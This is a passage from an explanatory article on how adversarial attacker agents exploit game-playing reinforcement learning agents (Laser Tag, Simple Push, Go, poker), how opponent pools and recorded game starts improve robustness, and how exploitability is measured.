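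In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score points by hitting each other with a beam. On average, attackers overtook an agent trained by self-play in fewer than 15 million steps. Against agents trained with 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents, they generally needed more steps as the pool grew, and with 80 opponents they needed almost twice as many as against self-play. But training against 80 opponents took the defender about 2 billion steps, compared with 25 million for self-play. The attackers therefore needed only about 1.5% as many steps as the defender, down from nearly 60%.

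Attackers that kept training also eventually beat the pool-trained agents. Against the self-play agents, the attackers' average result got worse after 20 million steps and varied widely from run to run. Czempin and Gleave suspect this was because the attackers' training was unstable. Some of the self-play agents were hard to exploit even though they had no special defence.

The second game, Simple Push, has a defender who knows which of two landmarks is the real target and an aggressor who must infer it from the defender's behavior. Two opponents protected the aggressor as well as 16 did. Attackers had to train for at least as many steps as the agent to gain an advantage, and even with twice as many steps the advantage was small. Czempin and Gleave think that Simple Push offers only a handful of broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows much more variation. They suggest that the number of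 opponents an agent needs may depend on the number of broad strategies rather than the number of possible positions. This would fit the theorem by Czarnecki and colleagues that links the required pool size to the width of a game's layers.

Their opponents all had the same type of network and the same goal. AlphaStar's exploiters, which had different goals from the main agents, may have covered more of the strategy space with far fewer learners, but the two experiments can't be compared directly because they used very different games.

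### Covering positions

Simple Push also shows that an agent can be vulnerable because of inputs it has not learned to handle. The standard attack failed in the original game but succeeded after Czempin and Gleave added a channel that let each player send one of 50 symbols to the other. The symbols did not otherwise affect the game, and a perfect policy would have ignored them. The attack also succeeded with 100 symbols but failed with 10.

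An agent can practise rare positions if some training games start from them, as some of KataGo's did after the discovery of the ring attack. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) start some training games from positions recorded in earlier play. The recorded players don't need to be good strategists, as long as their games reach the situations that matter.

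They tested this on Kuhn poker and the bidding game Goofspiel. To make the games harder to explore, they required players to walk 10 or 20 steps across a grid to carry out each choice. Players had just enough time for the walk and forfeited if they missed the target. The recorded positions came from 1,000 games by a scripted player who chose bets or cards at random but always walked correctly. Without the walks, starting games from recorded positions made no difference. With 20-step walks, ordinary self-play learned essentially nothing in Goofspiel, while agents that used recorded starts kept improving. Starting every game from a recorded position worked better there than starting half of them that way, because games played from the beginning mostly ended in forfeits.

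Starting in the middle of a game can distort what an agent learns when information is hidden. In the small poker game from earlier, the first player should bet with every winning card and one losing card in three, so a quarter of the bets are bluffs. Suppose training starts just after a bet, using records of a player who always bets. Half of those bets are bluffs, so the second player learns to match every bet. A first player who never bluffs can then earn half a chip per hand instead of a third of a chip. This problem doesn't arise in games of perfect information, because the best move in a position doesn't depend on how often the position comes up.

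Lanier and colleagues built a small game to test for this bias. When every training game started from a recorded position, the agent's exploitability stayed above 0.7, even without any walking. They fixed most of the problem by starting half of the games from the beginning and giving the network an extra input that distinguishes the two kinds of game. The network can then use the recorded starts to learn how to carry out its choices, and the normal starts to learn how often to make each one. Kuhn poker and Goofspiel showed little sign of the bias.

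Recorded positions help only if they include the ones an attacker will use. Records of human play might not have protected KataGo, because a network trained only on human games was also vulnerable to the ring attack.

### Testing whether coverage is enough

In a large game, the usual test is to train an attacker against the frozen agent. The attacker's winnings, which Finbarr Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind call approximate exploitability, give only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

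Zinkevich and colleagues' poker program shows how much the choice of attacker can matter. The program sorts hands into five strength classes in each betting round and treats all hands with the same history of classes alike. Because the simplified game was small enough, the researchers could compute exact best responses under different restrictions. The table shows the opponent's winnings in small bets per hand:

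| Classes the opponent can distinguish | Simplified betting | Full betting |
|---|---|---|
| Five per round | 0.011 | 0.027 |
| Ten per round | 0.053 | 0.065 |

The program played the same strategy throughout, but its measured weakness grew sixfold as the opponent was allowed to distinguish between cards more finely and given more options. An opponent who used every detail of the cards would win at least as much as the best of these opponents, and perhaps much more. For comparison, the program beat its strongest rival by 0.061 small bets per hand in a match of 40,000 hands.

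A trained attacker can miss weaknesses even without such restrictions, because its training may get stuck, as seems to have happened in the nine-round Go experiment. The Laser Tag attackers got worse on average if they trained for too long. A tester therefore needs several attackers with different starting points and should save versions of each during training. The most successful version gives the highest lower bound on the agent's exploitability, while an average over attackers can hide a successful one.

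Czempin and Gleave measure robustness by how many training steps an attacker needs to get ahead of the agent. This measure is useful for comparing agents even when all of them can be beaten, and it suits a developer who can limit how many games outsiders play against a system. But the result depends on the attacker's learning method, and a better method might need far fewer steps. It also covers only the training needed to find an attack the first time. After the ring attack became public, people used it against Go programs without training an attacker themselves.

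Any claim about robustness must therefore state how much compute the attacker had. In the Go experiment, after nine rounds of defence, the new attacker almost never won once the defender searched deeply, but an attacker with about five times as much compute won most of its games against the same defender at the same search setting.
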